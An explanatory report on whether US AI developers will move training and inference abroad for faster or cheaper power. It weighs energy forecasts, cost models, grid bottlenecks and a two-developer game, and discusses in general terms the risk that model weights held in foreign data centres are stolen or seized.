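# Moving AI Development Abroad for Cheap Energy, and the Security of Model Weights Held in Other Countries

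## What would move abroad, and the argument that it will

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need a great deal of electricity, but in parts of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, a new grid connection takes years. Some analysts expect this shortage, together with rivalry between the developers, to push part of the work into countries that offer power sooner or at lower cost. They also expect the move to endanger the models, because running a model abroad requires keeping a copy there, where foreign governments and spies can reach it more easily. By November 2026, President Donald Trump wanted to ban US companies from building data centres in other countries or put a "tremendous tax" on them, as Morales reported in *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* (2026). Hale's *We're going to keep it all in this country* (2026)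 takes its title from Trump's description of the aim.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Specialised chips run the model on enormous amounts of data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the final training run of a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers use many times as much computing on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release as they do on that final run, so "training abroad" could include much of this other work too.

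Inference means running the finished model. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers them. Developers also use inference to test a new model, have it write training examples for the next one, or give it research tasks such as writing and running code. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts this "inference for research" as part of developing a frontier model, alongside training. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development and half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

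Model weights are much easier to move than a data centre. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. A company could also ship the chips, but the substation, cooling plant and power contract would remain in the host state, the foreign country where the data centre is located.

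Nearly all the work at issue needs a complete copy of the weights on site. During training, the chips hold the weights in memory, and the developer saves copies as the run goes on. When a developer spreads a run over several sites, each site usually holds a full copy and exchanges updates with the others. Inference also needs the whole model, but on far fewer chips. *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024), an Institute for Progress report by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, puts the number at tens of chips for inference and tens of thousands for training. A small foreign site that answers users' questions with a frontier model therefore holds as much to steal as a giant training campus. Research inference may expose more, since developers run it on models they have not yet released. Some other jobs need no frontier weights, such as cleaning data, experimenting with small models,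 or passing users' requests on to a data centre at home.

Training and inference also differ in how freely they can move. Companies prefer to run inference near users, who notice delays. Training needs land, power, chips and skilled people, but little else ties it to a place, and Brookings likewise calls it far less dependent on location. However, a developer could also train in a remote part of its own country instead of going abroad.

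One company may own a data centre's chips, another may run the building, and a third may rent the computing, while the host state makes the law that applies to all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and, as Epoch AI describes, rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own very large amounts of hardware. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch's median estimate is that Anthropic was using computing capacity equal to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, nearly all of it owned by other companies. A developer that rents its hardware depends on the company it rents from to vet technicians and keep intruders out. When a cloud provider announces a foreign site, it may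 not disclose whose models will run there.

### Relocation and expansion abroad

Relocation means moving abroad AI work that the developer would otherwise have done in its home state, the country where it is based. Expansion abroad means building there in addition to home capacity, usually to serve local users. The two differ in what the developer would have done otherwise, which satellite photographs can't show. This distinction determines what a data centre abroad is evidence of. One in Riyadh that serves Saudi users, for example, is evidence of Saudi demand but not of a power shortage in Virginia.

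Early reporting did not separate relocation from ordinary expansion. In late 2024 Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said that energy constraints and regulation were increasingly pushing AI companies to build abroad. Its examples included a $5.3 billion commitment by Amazon's cloud arm to at least three data centres in Saudi Arabia, a fourth site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for the data centre company Equinix, and Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. Any of these might be ordinary expansion. A proposal in Brazil comes closer to relocation. The data centre company Scala pitched a campus of about 5 gigawatts (GW), which the Institute for Progress describes as meant for AI work whose power needs the United States could not meet. But this was only a proposal, and Scala does not develop frontier models. It is also unclear how much of Stargate UAE,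 OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, would otherwise have been built in the United States.

Training abroad is much better evidence of relocation than inference abroad, because nearness to users cannot explain a foreign training campus. The evidence would be stronger still if a developer sought power at home for a particular project, failed to get it, and then built the same project abroad. Transformer also relays a case in the opposite direction, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly discussed building in the UAE but turned to US sites after officials in Washington expressed concern.

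The distinction between relocation and expansion matters less for the safety of the weights. A frontier model that serves local users from a foreign site is exposed there whether or not any work has moved out of the home country. Expansion abroad is therefore relevant to how safe weights are in a host state, even though it cannot show that a shortage caused it. A ban on building abroad would also stop both a site for Brazilian users and a relocated training run.

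### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument has five premises, and each one raises a question that evidence can answer.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Power at home falls short of what developers need, or arrives too late. | How long do developers wait for power at home, and what does the wait cost them? |
| Other states supply it sooner or cheaper. | How much is cheap and fast power worth to a developer? |
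| Rivalry makes developers take the offer. | Why would one developer's move press others to follow? |
| Weights go where the chips are. | How much AI development has moved abroad so far, and of what kind? |
| Weights are less safe there. | How could thieves take them from a foreign site, what could a host government compel, and do security conditions hold? |

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, companies would not move abroad because of a shortage at home if the wait there were just as long. Time seems to matter more than price. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a data centre one year sooner. Even with enough generators, there could be a shortfall if developers cannot get permits or grid connections. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, argues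 that voters in both US parties have turned against data centres and that technology companies may look to Latin America for less resistance. Brookings reports that some counties already ban new construction and that bipartisan bills propose statewide bans.

For the reasons above, weights almost necessarily go where the chips are, but the developer still chooses which weights to send. It could serve last year's model from abroad and keep the newest at home. The argument also claims that weights are less safe abroad than at home, where security is not strong to begin with. Fist and Datta judge US developers and data centre operators ill-equipped to protect their systems from sophisticated attackers, and write that building at home will count for little if thieves can easily take the product. The argument therefore needs to show that a foreign site adds to the existing risk.

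### Three early statements

The case first appeared at length in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that training clusters will keep growing tenfold every two years, from about 10 MW in 2022 to 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030, which is more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner reported that power had already become the binding constraint, and that Middle Eastern governments were offering abundant power and giant clusters to win influence over the technology. The chapter warns that thieves might take the weights and perhaps pass them to China, and that the host government might seize the buildings and run the models itself, or merely make it known that it could.

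But Aschenbrenner thought the United States had enough energy to build the clusters at home. The chapter estimates that a 10 GW cluster would need only a few per cent of US natural gas production. Even 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and roughly $100 billion of gas power plants. The obstacles he saw were permits, utility regulation and the companies' own climate pledges, all of which he called "entirely self-made". He urged Americans to build at home, and predicted a move to the Gulf only if they did not.

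Fist and Datta, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated later in 2024 that the power AI data centres need worldwide could grow by 130 GW by 2030, while US generation would grow by only 30 GW. Much of that 30 GW would come from wind and solar plants that cannot run a data centre around the clock. Fist and Datta concluded that on this path most new AI capacity would have to be built outside the United States, and that even if the country reserved most of its AI power for training, most training might have to happen abroad.

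That comparison is weaker evidence for relocation than it appears, because it sets global demand against US supply and uses the highest of the report's five demand estimates. Some of the 130 GW would have been built near users in Europe or Asia anyway, which is expansion rather than relocation. The estimates based on work by the research company SemiAnalysis were 78 and 90 GW by 2028, and Goldman Sachs expected about 20 GW by 2030, less than the forecast growth in US generation. The report also recommended generating power on site, or "behind the meter", so that developers need not wait for the grid. The 30 GW forecast is for what the United States would build without much on-site generation.

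In January 2025 the research institute RAND published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim. Its key findings, which appear in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, connect the power shortage to the security problem. Grid connections in key regions such as Virginia take four to seven years, so US companies are exploring countries with better power and faster permits. Advanced models will attract sophisticated cyberattacks, and the risk rises significantly outside US borders, where oversight is limited. RAND told its newsletter readers that companies might have to relocate AI infrastructure abroad, with a greater risk of intellectual property theft.

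These early statements were not fully independent of one another. Pilz and Mahmood had made much the same case to the newsletter Transformer a few months earlier, alongside Fist, and the newsletter used the Institute for Progress's 130 GW figure. Pilz told Transformer that US agencies would be less able to investigate and prevent the theft of weights held abroad, which is one of the more concrete reasons to worry about their security. Pilz also said that a host country could help China without stealing any model, by renting it computing power or by training models and sending them there.

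Developers took up the argument within weeks of RAND's report. Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan in March. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the company asked for 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 and cautioned that developers might otherwise relocate training to authoritarian countries. Anthropic repeated the warning when the plan came out. Because a company that wants quicker permits has an obvious reason to give this warning, it is weak evidence that the company would move. The warning does show that at least one developer was willing to publicly name relocation as a possible response to a power shortage.

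### RAND's forecast and what followed

RAND forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially, compared with 88 GW for all data centres in 2022. The two forecasts imply growth of about 69 per cent a year. Working backwards from 2027 at that rate gives roughly 40 GW for 2026 and 24 GW for 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in existence at the end of 2025 would require about 30 GW, which is close to the peak demand of New York State and above RAND's projection. Epoch multiplied the number of chips sold by their maximum rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and everything else in the building, so the estimate is for every chip running at full power and is not measured consumption. The assumptions in the Institute for Progress report imply a multiplier of about 1.9 for an H100, which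 would lower the estimate to about 23 GW. With either multiplier, demand has grown at least about as fast as RAND projected.

Single sites are on course to exceed RAND's forecast for 2028. RAND thought that a training run might need 1 GW in one place by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. The largest site that Epoch AI (2026) tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW for its computing hardware alone by the second quarter of 2028. That figure is for planned capacity, and Epoch's estimates of this kind are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, but even the low end of that range is well above 1 GW. Anthropic has projected that it will need sites of 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028 to develop a single model. For 2030, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest runs to draw between 4 and 16 GW, which is consistent with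 RAND's 8 GW.

There is less support for the claim that this demand will push AI development abroad. The biggest planned site on Epoch's list is in Wisconsin. OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 GW at its US sites by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, although only 0.3 GW of that was running in April 2026. Ostrovsky thinks US supply will "probably" keep up, chiefly because energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the hardware can usually pay for the power too. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, a later brief, also finds that reforms to permits and grid connections could materially expand the power available by 2030. Splitting a training run between sites would ease the problem further. Epoch has sketched a 10 GW run across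 a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

RAND was right about how much power AI would need, but that demand alone has not stopped companies from building new data centres in the United States. Brookings, writing eighteen months later, still lists waits for grid connections, scarce equipment and local opposition as constraints, but it also notes that the country is among the fastest in the world at getting electricity to a new site. It is still unclear how much of the additional work will go abroad.

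### Four risks of a foreign site

Brookings identifies four kinds of risk in building frontier AI infrastructure abroad, in a paper that opens a series with funding from Google's philanthropic arm. The first is theft and sabotage, which includes copying weights, damaging hardware or software, and gaining covert access to watch or manipulate a system. The second is foreign jurisdiction. A host government may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve US interests. The third is dependency, which builds up more slowly. Once much of a country's AI capacity is abroad, and is slow and costly to rebuild, the host can use that as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that data centres will ever become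 so concentrated. The fourth is physical attack, such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

The risks Brookings lists go beyond stolen weights. A developer can lose its chips to a drone strike or a quarrel with the host country, but because weights are small, it can keep a 2-terabyte copy at home and then needs only somewhere to run the model. A backup cannot undo a theft, because the developer cannot recall a copy that someone else holds. Brookings says how much these risks matter depends on who operates the site, what work runs there and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. It does not conclude that they rule out foreign sites.

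## How much cheap and fast power is worth to a developer

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $61 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. Building the same site in a country where electricity costs half as much would save about $31 million a year. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a site of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new. The yearly saving on electricity therefore equals less than five days of that revenue.

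Electricity is a small share of a developer's costs because the chips are so expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put US power at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and find that it costs less than 5 per cent of revenue. They cite an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that the chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. According to Bank of America, computing equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and its price is similar around the world. Land accounts for about 1 per cent. A host state with cheap land and labour can therefore reduce only a small part of the cost.

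The saving grows relative to revenue as the chips age. Once better chips come out, the older ones rent for less, and monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions before the owner replaces them. At $50 million a month, the $31 million saving equals about 19 days of revenue. The saving also recurs every year, while a site can open early only once, so a comparison of cheap power with fast power has to cover the site's whole life.

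### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they estimated what the owner would spend on chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes, and how long the site would take to open. They made each estimate twice, once for a site that waits for a grid connection and once for a site that starts on its own gas turbines or engines, and averaged the two.

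In this estimate, the revenue comes from renting out chips. The estimate assumes a starting price of $10 an hour for Nvidia's GB200, a little below the cheapest on-demand price in May 2026, and that customers use 70 per cent of the hours on offer. At those rates, it takes roughly 40,000 chips to earn $200 million a month. The rent then falls each year, and the owner installs new chips every four years. After twelve years, the estimate adds a final value of eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

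The last step in the calculation is to discount money that arrives later, which is worth less, by about 6 per cent for each year of waiting. They estimate that capital costs a large technology company this much after inflation. For a US site, the total is roughly $10 billion, which they call its life cycle value. They then change one assumption at a time.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss in life cycle value |
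|---|---|
| The site opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| The site opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The site opens six months late | $353 million |
| The state withdraws its tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity costs 50 per cent more | $221 million |
| The site opens three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
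| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| A hot climate raises the power needed for cooling | $60 million |

The moderate tariff is 20 per cent on servers assembled in Taiwan, and buyers pay 60 per cent of it. The one-year delay costs about 5.5 per cent of the site's value, or roughly $550 million.

Nearly all of that $550 million comes from discounting. At a discount rate of 6 per cent a year, $10 billion received one year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. In this calculation, a late owner still earns the full twelve years of revenue, only later. A developer competing with others may never recover the lost year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how an early start can compound, because more computing power leads to better models, which bring in more customers and more money for the next model. A 6 per cent discount rate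 does not capture this, so their figure is probably too low for a frontier developer, though it suits a landlord with a waiting list of tenants better.

Losses from more expensive electricity rise in proportion to the price, so price can be converted into time. An owner could pay about 2.2 times the US price for power that came a year sooner and still break even. Half-price electricity would add about $220 million to the value of a US site, but the owner would lose the same amount by opening a little under four months late. A country that offered electricity at half the US price but took four months longer to supply it would therefore have no advantage.

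But price can matter as much as time when the price difference is large enough. Industrial electricity in the United Kingdom, where OpenAI has paused its Stargate UK project, costs about three times as much as in the United States. On the same scale, a US site paying British prices would lose about $880 million, as much as it would from an 18-month delay. Time matters much more than price in the Carnegie results partly because the largest price increase tested is a doubling.

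### How fast each country builds

Time to power is the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, with most of the other countries between two and three years. Reaching full capacity takes about another year everywhere. The US figure assumes a state that welcomes data centres, such as Texas, and is the average of 18 months for a site with its own power and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection.

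The UAE ranks first, with a site there worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, and Germany ranks last. These figures assume peace, and in the report's war scenarios the UAE falls behind the United States. The order also depends on how long projects take. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less, but would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

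Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the UAE's 3.5 per cent lead largely to speed, but a two-month head start can explain only part of it. On a $10 billion site, the lead is worth $350 million. If three months are worth $178 million, two months are worth about $120 million, so the rest must come from taxes or other costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also note that GovAI, a research organisation, found no substantial cost advantage for the UAE.

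A lead of 3.5 per cent gives a developer that can build in Texas on a normal schedule little reason to go to Abu Dhabi. The reason is much stronger when a particular US project is delayed. On these figures, a developer facing an extra year's wait at home would do better in four of the nine other countries. The case for relocation therefore depends less on average build times than on how many US projects are delayed and whether those projects could go to another state instead.

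### How far to trust the ranking

The build times partly depend on judgement. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from 23 large sites tracked by Epoch AI, of which 20 had usable start dates. Sites with their own power took 13 months on average, and sites on the grid took 25. The team added five months to both figures because queues have lengthened and because Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. Epoch has to infer when a site started running, partly from satellite photographs, and moves its estimate later if there is no sign of cooling or power equipment.

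The evidence for countries other than the US is thinner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based their UAE estimate largely on a single project, Stargate UAE, which is still under construction, and their estimate for India's grid mainly on two sites built by the data centre company Colt. The estimates also depend heavily on the starting date used. Colt opened a site in Mumbai six years after buying the land, but the report's appendix lists its Mumbai project at about three and a half years, apparently because it counts from a later date. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their US estimate and moderate to low confidence in the rest.

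They also assume that a site earns the same revenue in every country, yet revenue affects value more than anything else in the model. A 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a site's value, so a US site that earned 2 per cent more than one in the UAE would close the 3.5 per cent gap. When they checked what Google and Amazon charge for older chips, prices in most of the countries were within a 10 per cent band, and South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. Such differences could easily reorder the ranking for a company that sells computing to local customers. The assumption is safer for training, since a finished model is worth the same wherever the developer trained it.

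A 100 MW site is also small by current standards. The largest AI data centres reached that size in mid-2024, and Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has since doubled about every ten months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most costs grow with capacity, so the results should hold for a 1,000 MW site. If so, a year's delay at that size would cost more than $5 billion. Their US build times also come mostly from sites far larger than 100 MW, although the times cover only the first phase. The harder problem for a frontier training site is finding a gigawatt or more of power in one place, which a model of a 100 MW site cannot address.

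### Does power limit building in the United States?

People who argue for relocation assume that US projects will run late for lack of power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing. Rated US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, and planners can count on only a fraction of that wind and solar capacity when demand peaks. The largest US grid operator, PJM, treats 34 per cent of an onshore wind farm's rated output and 13 per cent of a solar farm's as dependable, compared with 84 per cent for a coal plant. Applying these percentages, CSIS finds that dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk.

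SemiAnalysis is also pessimistic about the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2027 no dependable supply will be left over after subtracting peak demand and the reserve that regulators require. The grid is gaining barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, while SemiAnalysis expects data centres alone to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver gas turbines and large transformers, up from about 18 months. The two sources are not fully independent, because CSIS uses SemiAnalysis data on planned data centres. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts to the industry.

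Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), a magazine article, argues that the bottleneck is the process for connecting new plants and customers to the grid, and that there is no energy shortage. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Grid operators study requests in the order they arrive, and developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Many such requests are speculative, or duplicates from developers who apply in several places and build in one, so the queue greatly exaggerates how much they will build.

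If connection is the problem, new rules could help sooner than new power plants. Texas lets a power plant connect before the surrounding lines have been upgraded, as long as it cuts its output when those lines are overloaded. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will add months, not years, to data centre construction. It assumes that US AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030, which is above its own range of 30 to 80 GW, and considers three sources of supply. The first is gas, since two of the three largest turbine makers plan to build more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030. The second is solar, which at the 2024 rate of installation would add another 200 GW in five years, equivalent to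 about 40 GW of steady supply. The third is spare capacity on the existing grid, which is sized for a few hours of extreme demand. One study found that the grid could take on 76 GW of data centres if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, during those hours.

Supply is tighter than it looks from these numbers. The turbine makers sell worldwide, and US customers provide only 20 to 40 per cent of their revenue. If the same share of the 200 GW went to the United States and planners counted on 80 per cent of it, as Epoch suggests for gas, all US customers together would get 32 to 64 GW. Adding solar brings the total to about 70 to 105 GW, and AI companies would have to outbid everyone else for most of it. The plan therefore probably needs data centres to cut their demand at peak hours, and Epoch concedes that nobody has tried this at close to the scale required. Epoch's stronger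 argument, which Ostrovsky repeats, is that developers who can pay for chips can pay for power, because the chips in leading data centres cost roughly ten times as much.

Some developers already pay more to get power sooner, by generating it on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site power in part of 2026. It also reports that Google, long reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus. On-site power costs more than grid power, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of waiting. In the Carnegie model, even buying turbines at twice the normal price costs the owner less than a three-month delay.

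On-site power also has limits. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out of turbines through 2028, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that gas turbines can easily supply the largest campuses, which need several gigawatts. Turbines also pollute, and xAI ran some before it had the permits. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells have eased the turbine shortage more than many people expected. Developers have also become less demanding about reliability. Meta's target for many of its AI data centres is only 99 per cent uptime, which allows for more than three and a half days of outages a year and saves the cost of backup generators.

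The two sides disagree much more about the grid than about whether the data centres will be built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are among the most pessimistic about the grid, yet they forecast record construction in the United States, with well over half of new data centres from 2028 generating their own power. CSIS finds that developers who cannot get power in Virginia are looking elsewhere in the country, especially for training. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data centres, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. So far, the evidence suggests that a shortage in one state mostly moves training to another. Developers would face much stronger pressure to go abroad if Texas and similar states also ran out of ways to supply power quickly.

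### A second model

In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modelled where the world's new data centres would go by 2030 if a single planner could place them anywhere. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, taking account of electricity, water, fibre-optic cables and land, and combined these with a map of more than 240,000 high-voltage power lines. They then searched for the arrangement with the lowest C + λK, where C is the yearly cost of building and running the new data centres, K is the capacity still waiting for a connection, and λ is the penalty per unit of that capacity. They repeated this for 36 scenarios, combining four forecasts of data centre growth with nine climate policies.

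If every region tries to solve its own power problems, 10 to 15 per cent of the world's data centre capacity is still waiting for a connection in 2030. If the planner can move the delayed capacity between regions, more than 95 per cent of it comes online. The United States is the largest source, accounting for 45 to 47 per cent of the capacity that moves. When growth is slow, Canada receives the largest share, 47 per cent, and Norway receives 18 per cent. When growth is fast, the best sites in Canada and the Nordic countries fill up, so Canada's share drops to 29 per cent and much of the capacity moved out of Europe goes to the Middle East instead.

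Distance helps explain this pattern. Qu and colleagues require most services to respond within 100 milliseconds. Processing takes 5 milliseconds and a signal's round trip takes 0.012 milliseconds per kilometre, so a data centre can be at most about 7,900 kilometres from its users. The Gulf is close enough to serve Europe but not Virginia, which is about 11,000 kilometres away. Frontier training has no such limit, but Qu and colleagues do not model it separately. They allow only a quarter of the work on AI servers to be done anywhere in the world.

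The two models use very different methods but give similar results on several points. Qu and colleagues find that grid limits, which add as much as $1.13 per watt, are the main reason grid-connected sites cost more to build in North America than elsewhere. Canada, Finland and the UAE, three of the four countries that overtake a delayed United States in the Carnegie ranking, are also in the regions that Qu and colleagues find most attractive. Both results suggest that if power did push US developers abroad, many of the best sites would be in allied countries with cold climates.

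Estimates of the cost of staying at home differ. Qu and colleagues calculate that moving data centres abroad cuts average construction costs from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. The higher figure is for sites that generate their own power, and it includes the land for generation, which alone adds $2.11 per watt in the United States. For a site with 100 MW of computing equipment, the saving would be about $810 million, more than the cost of a year's delay in the Carnegie model. In that model, doubling the price of on-site turbines costs the owner $168 million, which implies that the turbines cost only about $1.70 per watt. Developers in a hurry are mostly buying gas turbines, which need much less land than solar panels or wind turbines, so the Carnegie figure is probably closer to what they would pay.

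The $17.70 and $9.60 also leave out chips and servers, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so a 46 per cent cut in construction costs is a much smaller cut in the total. The model also leaves out export licences, the risk of theft and the possibility that a government might object to the move. It does exclude countries where investors would struggle to recover their money, and it adds a premium for country risk. Its results are best understood as an estimate of where data centres make economic sense, not a forecast of what companies will do.

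### Bitcoin mining

Electricity prices matter far more to Bitcoin miners than to AI developers. Miners run specialised chips to solve a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever solves it first. The reward is the same everywhere, and the machines are much cheaper than AI chips. In a 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, electricity made up more than 80 per cent of miners' cash running costs. Before 2021, many Chinese miners moved their machines every year to wherever power was cheapest, using hydropower in Sichuan in the rainy season and coal power in northern China in the dry season.

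In 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, and the industry moved within months. The Cambridge centre estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44 per cent in May to almost nothing in July. Between April and August, the US share rose from 17 to 35 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 per cent. By September, China was back at about 22 per cent, apparently because miners there carried on in secret. The estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so both the fall and the recovery may be exaggerated.

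Miners could leave quickly because their machines run in almost any warehouse or shipping container with a power supply. An AI training site needs far more elaborate cooling and networking, and takes about two years to build even in the fastest countries. The miners also moved because of a ban, not because of a better price abroad. Some soon had to move again because Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and cut off their supply in early 2022.

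## Why one developer's move presses others to follow

A developer that starts late can lose customers as well as revenue, so whether it builds abroad depends partly on what its competitors do. Two developers could both move even though each would prefer that neither had.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each decide whether to train at home or in a country that supplies power sooner. The numbers here are illustrative and measure each developer's gain or loss compared with both staying. A developer that moves alone gains 5 from having capacity earlier and loses 1 to expected theft (the loss from a theft multiplied by the added chance of one), for a net gain of 4. The developer that stays loses 4. If both move, neither gets ahead, but both still bear the risk of theft, so each loses 1.

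| | B stays | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 4 |
| **A moves** | A: 4, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B stays, A gets 0 by staying and 4 by moving. If B moves, A loses 4 by staying and only 1 by moving. A therefore does better by moving whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both move and end up with −1, although both could have had 0 by staying. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay does not solve it unless someone can enforce the promise, because each developer gains 4 by breaking it while the other keeps it.

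The developer's expected loss of 1 covers only the company's own losses from a theft, such as sales lost to a copy of its model. The home state also loses tax revenue and some bargaining power with the host when a developer moves, and a hostile government might use a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons research. If the home state's losses come to 6 for each developer that moves, it loses 12 when both move, on top of the 2 that the developers lose, and neither developer takes the 12 into account.

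Some analysts doubt that the home state loses at all. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer from the Middle East Institute in Washington, calls the Gulf states an "external accelerator" for American AI. They bring money and speed, and data centres that run on US chips and cloud software would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. Soliman's condition is that the United States shapes the rules and secures the systems. If it did, the home state's loss of 6 might shrink or even become a gain.

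### What would keep both developers at home

Both developers stay if the private risk is large enough compared with the gain from moving. With these numbers, moving is the better choice whatever the other developer does only if expected theft losses are below 4. Between 4 and 5, one developer gains by moving, but the other then does better by staying. Above 5, neither gains by moving.

Developers may normally stay at home, since in the Carnegie model the UAE's advantage was only about 3.5 per cent, or $350 million on a 100 MW site. If a developer expected a theft to cost it $5 billion (again an illustrative figure), the advantage would disappear once moving raised the chance of theft by 7 percentage points. The dilemma is much more likely to arise when a project at home is badly delayed.

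A shared rule also works. If the home state imposed a fine of more than 4 on any developer that moved, both would stay and get 0 instead of the −1 they each get without the rule, so they might support a rule that restricts them both. But a rule that binds only A leaves A worse off, because B moves and gains 4 while A gets −4. US export licences for advanced chips can act as a shared limit on American developers, but they do not stop a foreign rival from building faster in its own country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the same pressure between states, and argue that a closer race with China would push democracies to cut corners on safety.

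Liability would make developers pay for harm they now leave out of their calculations. If a developer had to cover the home state's full loss of 6, its expected cost of moving would rise from 1 to 7 and it would stay. If investigators could trace only half of all thefts, the expected payment would fall to 3 and the total cost to 4, so a developer that expected its rival to stay would still gain 1 by moving. A stolen copy of a model may be hard to trace, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

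If developers can build sites quickly at home, they have no reason to move abroad, but they still race each other. A developer that gets the same head start in its own country gains 5 and avoids the added risk of theft. If both developers do this, their gains cancel and each ends up with 0, instead of the −1 each would get if both moved abroad.

### What host states offer

Host states can increase what a developer gains by moving, and several are trying to. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, whereas a large US project may need the cooperation of several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Gulf governments can override political opposition.

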